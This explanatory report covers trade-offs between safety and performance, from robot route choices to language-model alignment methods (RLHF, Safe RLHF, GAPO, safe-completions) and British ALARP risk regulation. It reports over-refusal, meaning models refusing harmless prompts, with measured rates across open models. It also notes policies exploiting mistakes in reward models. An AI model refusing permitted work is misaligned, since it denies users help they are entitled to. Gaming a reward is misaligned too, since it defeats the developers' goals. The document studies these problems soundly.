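The differences between these rules are easiest to see if we change the robot's options and keep the rules the same. The table assumes that the robot may randomise.

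| Change | Equal weights | Safety at least 4 | Safety first, no slack | Safety first, slack of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ridge and valley tie | (6, 4) | (0, 10) | (6, 4) |
| The ridge's performance rises to 20 | (20, 0) | (12, 4) | (0, 10) | (12, 4) |
| The valley closes | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (10, 0) |
| A new route scores (9, 9.9) | (9, 9.9) | (9.6, 4) | (0, 10) | (9.6, 4) |

Weights don't guarantee any particular level of safety. When the ridge gets faster, a robot that maximises the weighted sum goes there on every trip. Owners who would trade a point of safety for a point of performance should welcome this, but those who chose equal weights because the resulting behaviour looked sensible may not.

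The threshold protects safety in all four cases, but scores above 4 earn no extra credit. When the new route appears, the robot could score 9.9 for safety but gives up 5.9 of those points to gain 0.6 points of performance. Choosing the threshold also involves an easily overlooked value judgement that a score of 3.9 is unacceptable whatever the benefit and a score of 9.9 is no better than 4. Someone has to justify choosing 4, often before anyone knows how much performance will be lost.

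Under strict priority, the robot ignores the new route and gives up 9 points of performance for a tenth of a point of safety. If staying in the depot were slightly safer than the valley, the robot would never leave. Slack fixes this, but the robot measures it from the best available option, so the standard drops when the options get worse. With the valley closed, the highest safety score is 4, and a slack of 6 permits the ridge. A fixed threshold doesn't drop, but it may leave no permitted policy if the middle road closes too.

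Combining an objective with a constraint handles these cases better. If the robot maximises the sum of the two scores among policies with a safety score of at least 4, it gets (12, 4) when the ridge improves, (4, 4) when the valley closes and (9, 9.9) when the new route opens. SPIBB has the same structure, with the current policy's scores as the minimum. Eastwood and colleagues' planner does too, since it limits risk and also treats the remaining risk as an objective.

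The owners then have to supply both a minimum and an exchange rate. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the choice of thresholds a general problem for constrained methods. It partly addresses this by counting events, such as a car leaving the drivable area, so that the threshold is a permitted frequency instead of a score on an abstract scale. A frequency is easier to understand and debate, but people still have to decide what frequency to allow.

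## Do these results hold for language models trained to be helpful and safe?

In theory, weighted sums work well for language models, because these models sample their words at random and the usual training method adds a penalty that leaves exactly one best policy for each choice of weights. In practice, training often fails to reach the Pareto front, and at least some of the measured conflict between helpfulness and safety comes from the training data and the scoring.

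### Two scores and a penalty

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability of each possible token. Developers usually score only the finished answer, so we can also treat a whole answer as one action.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, developers can train one reward model for each, so every policy has an expected score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

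A policy can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward models. To limit this, developers penalise it for straying from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence,

KL = E[ log π(answer) − log π_ref(answer) ],

where E averages over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. With weight w on helpfulness, the goal is to maximise

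w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness − β × KL.

### Why each weight has one best policy

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, analyse this problem using occupancy measures. Expected rewards are linear in the occupancy measure and the KL penalty is strongly convex in it, so blending two different policies averages their rewards but gives a penalty below the average of their penalties. If two policies tied for best at some weights, their blend would therefore beat them both, so each choice of weights has exactly one best policy. Because the problem is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy is also best for some weights.

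The guarantee applies to a modified front, as with CAPQL's entropy bonus. Jiang, Huang and Chen subtract the KL penalty from both objectives, and a policy on the front for these penalised scores may not be on the front for helpfulness and harmlessness. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead treats closeness to a reference policy as a separate objective, which makes clear that β sets another trade-off that somebody has to choose.

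### Where a real network can break the assumptions

The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to actions, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the policy reaches every state with at least some minimum probability. Jiang, Huang and Chen checked the last assumption on Deep Sea Treasure with a KL penalty. It held, but at some weights the least-visited of the 72 squares accounted for only about one hundred-millionth of the discounted time. A language model has far more states, one for every possible piece of text.

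A real network can represent only some policies, and developers often train just a small add-on to it. If the network can represent two policies but no blend of them, the front may have a dent. Developers could fill it by sending each prompt to one of two models at random. Training can also stop improving before it reaches the best policy the network can represent. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) notes that the problem is generally non-convex in the network's parameters, though simpler when viewed as a choice among policies. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, because of this non-convexity, a related convergence guarantee doesn't carry over directly to production training.

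*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights miss parts of the Pareto front because the map from parameters to objectives is non-convex. But that map is also non-convex in ordinary decision processes, where the set of achievable values is still convex if the policy can assign any probabilities to actions. The argument therefore depends on whether the network can represent the policies needed to make that set convex, which is hard to check for a large model.

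The theorem also does not apply when people run a model at a temperature of zero, because the model then always picks its most probable next token, which makes its policy deterministic.

### Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced models

Even when the theorem holds, a developer who trains models at evenly spaced weights may get very few compromises. Suppose a model can respond to a borderline question with a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal. Their (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), the same as those of the robot's three routes. The best policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to

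π_ref(answer) × exp(weighted score ÷ β).

If the reference model gives all three equally often and β = 1, six evenly spaced weights produce these results:

| Weight on helpfulness | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected helpfulness | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

Two of these models almost always refuse, two almost always answer in full, and there is nothing between 1.5 and 8.3. For a single prompt, Jiang, Huang and Chen derive how fast the policy moves along the front as the weight changes:

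speed = (1 ÷ β) × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × variance of (helpfulness − harmlessness),

where the variance is over the model's own answers. A model that nearly always refuses has a variance close to zero, so changing the weight has little effect. A model that is torn between refusing and answering in full has a high variance, and a small change in weight moves it a long way.

The formula also shows that a weaker penalty makes the movement more abrupt. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that when the penalty is weak, the model concentrates on the answers that are best for its training weights, and does worse than it could when judged by weights that favour a different answer.

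Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the length of the front covered, so a developer can choose weights that divide the total length equally. In the example, these weights are 0, 0.415, 0.476, 0.524, 0.585 and 1, and they give expected helpfulness of 0.0, 1.8, 3.8, 5.8, 7.9 and 10.0.

For larger problems, where the speed isn't known in advance, SURF estimates it during training:

1. Train a policy at each of several evenly spaced weights.
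2. Measure the straight-line distance between the scores of neighbouring policies, and add up these distances to estimate the length of front up to each weight.
3. Blend this estimate with the previous one, and choose new weights that divide the length equally.
4. Continue training each policy at its new weight, then repeat from step 2.

On Deep Sea Treasure with a KL penalty, the longest gap between neighbouring policies was 17 times the shortest when the weights were evenly spaced. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45.

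In the language-model test, Jiang, Huang and Chen trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to summarise Reddit posts at six weightings of two scores, one for the quality of the summary and one for its faithfulness to the facts. SURF cut the ratio of the longest gap to the shortest from 5.9 to 2.9, and the relative variation in gap length from 0.65 to 0.30. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, but the standard deviation between batches of prompts was over 0.3. Averaging the parameters of the two most extreme models, which takes less compute, reached a hypervolume of only 0.75.

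This supports the claim about spacing, but it doesn't test whether weights reach the whole front, because computing a detailed reference front would have required too much computation. It also doesn't involve safety. Even the spacing depends on the units of the scores. If a developer multiplies the harmlessness score by ten, SURF will spread the models mainly along that score.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

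In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which replaces fixed weights with a limit on expected harm. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then maximises expected helpfulness within that limit. A multiplier adjusts the weight on harm during training.

The KL penalty removes one theoretical objection to multipliers, that several policies can tie for best at the right multiplier. With the penalty, only one policy is best at that multiplier, and it is also the best policy within the limit.

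One of these is expense, since developers must train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) instead builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

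A limit on average harm also allows some very harmful answers. The same paper describes two alternatives. HC-RLHF requires the model to be safe with high confidence, and RAD replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of harm.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. For the robot, with a required safety score of 4, this means maximising

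performance − λ × max(0, 4 − safety).

With λ = 100, the ridge scores −390, the middle road 4 and the valley 0, so the rule selects the middle road. No weighted sum can do this, but the rule can because its penalty isn't linear in safety. If expected performance can vary by at most 10 points, the best policy misses the safety requirement by at most 10 ÷ λ, or 0.1 points. Human evaluators preferred the resulting language model in about 60% of comparisons, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Pandit and colleagues also built a new cost model, so the preference can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

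Limits and weights can also be combined. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises a weighted sum of some objectives while requiring others to meet a minimum. Researchers still use Safe RLHF's original problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained objective and tests a new algorithm on it.

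### Comparing the methods

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, compared several methods on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. One of them, MGDA, searches for updates that improve both objectives at once. Their own method, GAPO, does the same but first rescales the two gradients, so that an objective with little left to gain doesn't dominate the update. Higher scores are better in every column.

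| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of answers that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Adaptive weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 80% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

The last three methods all dominate Safe RLHF. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting the safety limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and the model received little training on harmlessness. A limit is supposed to work this way, but that doesn't explain why Safe RLHF also gained less helpfulness than the others. A method that maximised helpfulness within the limit would have scored at least 7.48, so the shortfall probably comes from training rather than from using a limit.

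These scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they measure how well each method optimised its targets more than how people would judge the answers. GAPO still did better than Safe RLHF when GPT-4o judged their answers on separate sets of prompts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also compared a weighted version of GAPO with an ordinary weighted sum at four settings of the weights. GAPO was mostly better at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on helpfulness, and the weighted sum was slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. This isn't good evidence of a dent in the frontier, because an ordinary weighted sum could settle at the same policy as weighted GAPO. Weighted GAPO scales both gradients to the same length before adding them, and it settles where they cancel out. The unscaled gradients cancel at the same policy under some other weights. GAPO's lead may reflect steadier training.

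OpenAI used a nonlinear scalarisation to train GPT-5, which it released in 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) score each answer from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on safety, then multiply the two scores. If we divide the scores in the borderline example by 10, the full answer and the refusal both get 0, while the partial answer gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The product therefore ranks the partial answer first, which a weighted sum never does. Choosing at random between a full answer and a refusal still gives 0, because each answer's scores are multiplied before any averaging.

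A controlled experiment compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The first learned when to refuse, and the second learned from the product of its helpfulness and safety scores. Human reviewers rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the first. They found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first in 30%, with ties in the rest. The second model also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers considered clearly unsafe.

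These are large gains in helpfulness with no measured loss of safety, but the baseline was refusal training, not a weighted sum. The helpfulness score also gives credit for offering safe alternatives, which may have contributed more to the gains than the multiplication did. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness within safety constraints, but the product still allows trade-offs. An answer with full helpfulness and a safety score of 0.5 scores higher than a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.4.

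Other nonlinear scalarisations can be hard to train, as Ambadkar and colleagues found with PPO. They may also be unnecessary if the objectives barely conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Chebyshev scalarisation to improve the software around coding agents. On SecRepoBench, a test of secure coding, early rounds produced two designs, neither of which dominated the other, but by the last round one design was best on both objectives.

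### Is the conflict a real limit?

Training a model on one score can damage the other. In the Mistral-7B experiment, training for helpfulness alone reduced the share of harmless answers from 69% to 39%, while the model trained for harmlessness alone refused most prompts. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) cites several studies for the view that such objectives inherently compete. But these results come from particular training methods, and better policies may exist.

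In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found both a trade-off between safety and helpfulness and better policies. The experiments used 144 simulated tasks in which an agent can cause harm while carrying out a mostly legitimate request, such as changing a patient's dose without checking the records. Plaut used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety, helpfulness or both. Across all training set-ups, changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a single downward-sloping line, which explained 77% of the variation. Training on both only produced another point near that line.

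Yet GPT-5.1, which Plaut didn't train, scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, both out of 3. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models Plaut did train, scored 2.25 and 1.39 before the extra training. An agent can typically score 3 on both with the simple strategy of gathering information before acting. The line was therefore not the Pareto front for these tasks. Plaut doesn't determine the cause, which may be DPO or a lack of data, since far fewer pairs of answers were available for the combined training.

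Comparisons between finished models also suggest that many are far from the front. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, five of the models had these results:

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Gives unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
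|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen dominates Llama and Airavata, so their extra refusals buy no safety. The lack of correlation doesn't mean that the trade-off disappears, however, because it mixes good models with bad ones. Among the three undominated models, moving from Qwen to Falcon removes the last 0.16 points of unsafe answers but adds 8.67 points of needless refusals. Moving from Qwen to DeepSeek avoids 0.54 points of refusals but adds 29.55 points of unsafe answers. This front has a sharp outward corner, and a weighted sum of the two rates would choose Qwen at any weight between about 0.02 and 0.98. (The exact rates of unsafe answers are less certain, because they varied considerably with the model that judged them.)

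*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that some needless refusals occur because the model learns to associate refusing with harmless phrases that appear in harmful training prompts. Adding harmless training examples with similar phrases markedly reduced these refusals, and the success rate of harmful requests on one test still fell from 85% to 10%. Some tension between safety and helpfulness remained, since the model resisted more harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones when the added examples were less similar to the trigger phrases.

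The reward models can create a conflict too. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons, so when people compare two harmless answers, it is trained to give one of them a higher harm score. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and Pandit and colleagues show that the comparisons can cause the model to rate a safe answer as unsafe. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rates the reply "call a locksmith" as unsafe, apparently because of its keywords. A policy trained on such scores has to avoid some harmless answers to be rated safe. The remedy that Pandit and colleagues propose may create another conflict, because they label any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

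Better data and scoring can't remove the conflict when the same answer would help both a legitimate user and an attacker. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge remotely. A fireworks technician and a bomb-maker could send exactly the same prompt, and the model has to treat them alike because the prompt doesn't reveal their intentions. If 99 in 100 senders are technicians, giving full details helps all of them but also helps one bomb-maker, whom the model can stop only by refusing the technicians too. A partial answer may be a better compromise, but within a single exchange no policy can give the details only to the technicians. A developer could improve on that by giving the model more information, such as proof that the user holds a licence.

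## What must an expert know to choose a point on the front?

A Pareto front shows how much performance is lost with each gain in safety, but whoever chooses a point on it must still judge whether the gain is worth the loss. That judgement depends on facts about the harm and on people's values, both of which have to come from outside the decision process.

Suppose a company can run its warehouse robots at three speeds. Lower numbers are better in both columns. (A minus sign in front of each would turn them into scores like the ones used so far.)

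| Plan | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.01 | £400,000 |
| Medium | 0.03 | £250,000 |
| Fast | 0.10 | £200,000 |

None of these plans dominates another. To choose one, the company's safety expert needs answers to several questions:

- What does each score mean in actual harm and benefit?
- How much does one more unit of safety cost at each point, and how much is it worth?
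- Is any plan too dangerous whatever it saves?
- Who bears the risk?
- How wrong could the estimates be?

### What a score stands for

An expected death is itself a harm, but most scores are related to harm less directly. The delivery robot's owners can't judge whether to raise its safety score from 4 to 5 until they know whether the increase would prevent a few scratched parcels or a broken leg. Wind farm operators face the same difficulty. Running turbines harder produces more power but wears out their parts, and Hayes and colleagues note that how the loads on a turbine affect its future costs is still an open problem. Designers often combine power and load in a weighted sum anyway, using weights based on the operators' expertise.

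The expert also needs to know what the scores leave out. A taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reviewed British nuclear regulation. Its report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Burning gas also harms people's health. Regulators can't count the benefits of replacing gas when they judge a single safety measure, so a front that plots a plant's safety against its cost omits the harm to people if the plant opens late.

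### The exchange rate at each point

Moving from Fast to Medium costs £50,000 a year and prevents 0.07 deaths, which is about £710,000 per death prevented. Moving from Medium to Slow costs £150,000 and prevents 0.02 deaths, or £7.5 million per death.

Medium is therefore the best plan for anyone who would pay more than £710,000 but less than £7.5 million to prevent a death. The expert only needs to be confident that the figure falls within this range.

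### What a weight means

At £5 million per death, a weighted sum adds 5,000,000 × expected deaths to the yearly cost, and the lowest total wins. The weight of 5,000,000 doesn't mean that safety is five million times as important as money. It is a price in pounds per death, so it changes with the units. If we rescale the two weights so that they add up to 1, the same price looks like this:

| Unit of harm | Unit of cost | Weight on safety |
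|---|---|---|
| One death | £1 | 0.9999998 |
| One death | £1 million | 0.83 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of death | £1,000 | 0.005 |

All three rows express the same preference and select Medium. A reader who took the weights as measures of importance would think that the first row came from someone extremely concerned about safety and the last from someone who hardly cared about it.

If the designer changes the units but keeps the weights, the decision can change. With equal weights and costs in millions of pounds, a death counts as much as £1 million, and Medium scores best. If costs are instead in thousands, a death counts as much as £1,000, and Fast scores best.

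Rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 doesn't make equal weights neutral either. Costs in the warehouse span £200,000 and expected deaths span 0.09, so equal weights after rescaling imply a value of about £2.2 million per death avoided. If Slow cost £1 million a year instead of £400,000, the implied value would rise to about £8.9 million, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

"Is it worth £150,000 a year to prevent 0.02 deaths a year?" is a better question to ask an expert than "Is safety more important than cost?" because it includes the amounts. An expert can't tell from even a well-chosen weight how the policy will behave. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the weight on power output won't generally double the output. Evenly spaced weights can also produce very unevenly spaced policies.

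### As low as reasonably practicable

British law handles these exchange rates by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists call the resulting risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the legal definition, which comes from the 1949 case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, the owner of a workplace must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

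*ALARP "at a glance"*, from the workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless it can show that the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

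Most decisions need no calculation, because HSE expects companies to follow established good practice where it exists. For new or complicated hazards, a company may compare costs and benefits in money. It can then leave a measure out if

cost of the measure ÷ value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives a value of £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 for financial costs such as lost output.

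There is no official formula for the factor. HSE reports some rules of thumb, which go back to a 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. With the current value of a life, they imply these prices:

| Who is at risk | Factor | Price per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, low risk | 2 | £4.5 million |
| Workers | up to 3 | £6.8 million |
| Members of the public, high risk | 10 | £22.6 million |

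In the warehouse, moving from Medium to Slow costs £7.5 million per death prevented, or 3.3 times the official value. A factor of 3 would let the company stay at Medium, but a factor of 10 would require it to move to Slow.

### Risks that no saving can justify

Some risks are too high for this comparison to apply. HSE's tolerability framework divides risks into three regions. Cost-benefit analysis can't justify risks in the unacceptable region. Risks in the tolerable region are permitted if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the broadly acceptable region, regulators won't normally press for further reductions, although a company must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

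For members of the public, HSE's proposed boundary for "broadly acceptable" is a one-in-a-million risk of death per year from work activities. The Office for Nuclear Regulation converts this into a radiation dose. It assumes that each sievert (a unit of dose) adds 5% to a person's chance of dying of cancer, however small the dose. A one-in-a-million risk is then 0.02 millisieverts (mSv). The same assumption gives the risk at the legal dose limits:

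| Dose in a year | Added risk of death | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | Legal limit for workers |
| 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 | Legal limit for the public |
| 0.02 mSv | 1 in 1,000,000 | Regulator's target for the public |

These figures apply to radiation. HSE has said that other industries need not have exactly the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

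The taskforce considers the public target far too strict. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. The assumption behind the target is also uncertain at very low doses, but the government still regards it as the best tool available.

The exchange rate also varies within the tolerable region. According to the taskforce, nuclear practice uses a disproportion factor of 10 at the top of the region and 1 at the bottom. This follows HSE's account of the case law, in which cost should carry less weight when the risk is greater.

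These rules may soon change for the nuclear industry. The taskforce noted that a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, had called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the law, and it recommended asking simply whether a measure is proportionate. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government keeps the tolerability framework and promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to settle any changes by the end of 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

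### Who bears the risk

Expected deaths don't show how the risk is shared. Medium's 0.03 deaths a year could fall evenly on 300 workers, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If only three workers go near the robots, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 100, ten times the risk at the legal dose limit for radiation workers. Both cases are the same point on the front, so an expert who wants to apply a limit to individual risk also needs to know how the risk is divided among workers, which the front doesn't show.

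The costs of a death are also shared unevenly. HSE estimates that, of the total, the victim bears £2,012,000, the government £140,900 and the employer £111,200. A company that counted only its own losses would choose Fast, because it saves £50,000 a year compared with Medium, while the 0.07 extra deaths would cost the company less than £8,000. HSE warns that the figures for a single group aren't normally suitable on their own for deciding what is best for society.

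Sometimes a decision benefits one group and endangers another. Hayes and colleagues describe a lake behind a dam, where a higher water level helps farmers downstream but increases the flood risk for people on the shore. An expert can calculate how much irrigation the farmers lose for each reduction in flood risk, but that doesn't give the expert the authority to decide between the farmers and the residents.

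### A rule for choosing one plan

Eastwood and colleagues, whose planner produces a set of plans within a risk limit, propose a selection rule based on ALARP. It works through the plans in order of risk:

1. Start with the safest plan.
2. Compare it with the next safest. Divide the money saved by the extra expected deaths.
3. If the saving per extra death is above an agreed price, move to that next plan and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop and keep the current plan.

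They suggest £5 million per life as an example of the price, which is about 2.2 times HSE's current value. (The pseudocode in the paper has the test the wrong way round if we read it literally. It stops when extra safety is disproportionately expensive, and so keeps the plan that isn't worth its cost.)

In the warehouse, moving from Slow to Medium saves £7.5 million per extra death, so the rule is to make that move. Moving from Medium to Fast saves only £710,000 per extra death, so the rule is to stay at Medium. A weighted sum at the same price gives the same result, since Medium has the lowest total at £400,000, compared with £450,000 for Slow and £700,000 for Fast.

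Now suppose the figures are different:

| Plan | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year | Total at £5 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.01 | £400,000 | £450,000 |
| Medium | 0.03 | £350,000 | £500,000 |
| Fast | 0.05 | £100,000 | £350,000 |

Moving from Slow to Medium now saves £2.5 million per extra death, which is below the price, so the rule stops and keeps Slow. The weighted sum chooses Fast. Compared with Slow, Fast saves £300,000 for 0.04 extra deaths, or £7.5 million per death, which passes the rule's test. But the rule never makes that comparison, because Medium lies between Slow and Fast. Without Medium, the rule would choose Fast.

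Medium is unsupported, meaning that no single price on a death makes it the best plan. It beats Slow only if a death is valued at less than £2.5 million, and it beats Fast only if a death is valued at more than £12.5 million. If the company ran its robots at the slow speed for half the year and the fast speed for the other half, it would expect the same 0.03 deaths as with Medium and spend £100,000 less.

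In a dent like this, the result of comparing neighbours depends on where the company starts. Suppose it already uses Fast and will pay up to £5 million for each death prevented. Switching to Medium would cost £12.5 million per death prevented and switching to Slow £7.5 million, so the company would stay with Fast. With the original figures, it would reach Medium from either end.

The stepwise rule can err only on the side of safety, by stopping too early, because every step it takes is worthwhile at the agreed price. In the second example, this error costs the company £100,000 a year by its own valuation. Some owners may like that caution, but they would do better to raise the price openly than to rely on which plans happen to be available.

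An unsupported plan can be the right choice when there is a limit. If the company in the second example must not exceed 0.04 expected deaths a year, it cannot choose Fast. At HSE's figure of £2,264,000 per death, with no disproportion factor, Medium costs about £418,000 in total, less than Slow at about £423,000.

### How wrong could the estimates be?

With the original figures, Medium is best over a wide range of prices per death, but the choice is much more sensitive to the estimated risk. At £5 million per death, Medium and Slow tie if Medium causes 0.04 deaths a year instead of 0.03. If it causes more than 0.04, the company should choose Slow.

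HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless a company has already used pessimistic figures, it can't make a compelling case for rejecting a measure that costs less than three times the threshold. Slow costs £7.5 million per death prevented, which is 1.5 times the £5 million threshold. By this standard, the company hasn't shown that it may reject Slow, even though both the weighted sum and the stepwise rule chose Medium.

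### Should anyone put a price on a life?

Hayes and colleagues observe that many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical and economic concerns in a single score. One reply is that every choice implies a price. A company that picks Medium over Slow has declined to spend £7.5 million per death prevented, whether or not it did the calculation. The price also applies to small changes in risk, not to the life of an identified person. With 300 workers, the company is deciding whether to spend £500 a year per worker to reduce each worker's yearly risk of death by 1 in 15,000.

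This reply shows that choices imply prices, but not that any particular price is right. A better argument for stating the price is that unstated prices vary by accident. If one site spends £10 million per death prevented while another refuses to spend £1 million to prevent one, moving money from the first to the second could prevent ten deaths for every one it now prevents.

Others accept a price but object to a fixed one. HSE's checklist counts a death from cancer as twice as costly as other deaths, and the disproportion factor rises with the risk. With factors of 10 and 1, a company might have to spend £22 million to prevent one cancer death among people close to the legal limit, but could refuse to spend £3 million to prevent one among people whose risk is already very low. The argument for this is that people close to the limit each carry a far greater risk and so have a stronger claim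 to protection. The argument against it is that the £22 million could have prevented seven deaths in the second group. This is a disagreement about fairness, and better estimates won't settle it. It affects the choice of method, because a weighted sum uses the same exchange rate everywhere and can't express a preference for one that varies.

Multiplying by a small probability may also make preventing a disaster seem to be worth little. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 prices, eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283, or about £93,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. The sum is small because the expected number of deaths over the plant's lifetime is only 0.005. The disproportion factor allows for the severity of the event, but HSE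 considers a factor above 10 unlikely. People who think that 20 deaths at once are much worse than 20 separate deaths should include that in the objective, since the expected number of deaths doesn't distinguish between them.

The nuclear taskforce has the opposite concern, that too little calculation leads to too much spending. It found that most ALARP arguments in the industry are qualitative. In one case, designers added expensive air filters to a reactor, which reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. An explicit price would have shown that the filters were poor value, just as it shows when a company spends too little. HSE allows cost-benefit analysis to inform such decisions but not to settle them alone or to override good practice. The taskforce replies that good practice can become stricter with each new design, even when the risk hasn't increased.

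## How are experts' trade-offs obtained, and how has the choice been made in practice?

Experts can state weights before anyone computes a policy, compare pairs of outcomes, or choose from a computed Pareto front. Designers can also try to infer the trade-off from how experts behave. All four approaches are in use, but there is little research on how well they serve decision-makers.

If experts state weights in advance, the designer has only one problem to solve, but experts may not have a weight in mind. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys tools that help people choose among solutions. It cites research suggesting that people often work out their preferences while choosing, and that those preferences depend on the context. An expert might therefore reject a weight they gave months earlier after seeing the policy it produces.

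### Comparing pairs of outcomes

Suppose engineers are designing a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. A more cautious design prevents more near-collisions but gives more needless alerts. Let w be the number of needless alerts that are as bad as one near-collision. The best design is then the one with the lowest total of

needless alerts + w × near-collisions.

To find w, the engineers can ask an expert to choose between pairs of designs:

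1. Start with a range that surely contains w, say 0 to 800.
2. Show the expert two designs that would tie if w were in the middle of the range.
3. Discard the half of the range that is inconsistent with the answer.
4. Repeat from step 2 until one of the available designs is best at every remaining value of w.

The questions might go like this, with invented figures for a million flights:

| Safer design | Quieter design | Tie at w = | Expert prefers | Remaining range |
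|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 near-collisions, 1,000 alerts | 4 near-collisions, 200 alerts | 400 | Safer | 400–800 |
| 2 near-collisions, 1,000 alerts | 3 near-collisions, 400 alerts | 600 | Quieter | 400–600 |
| 1 near-collision, 1,200 alerts | 3 near-collisions, 200 alerts | 500 | Safer | 500–600 |

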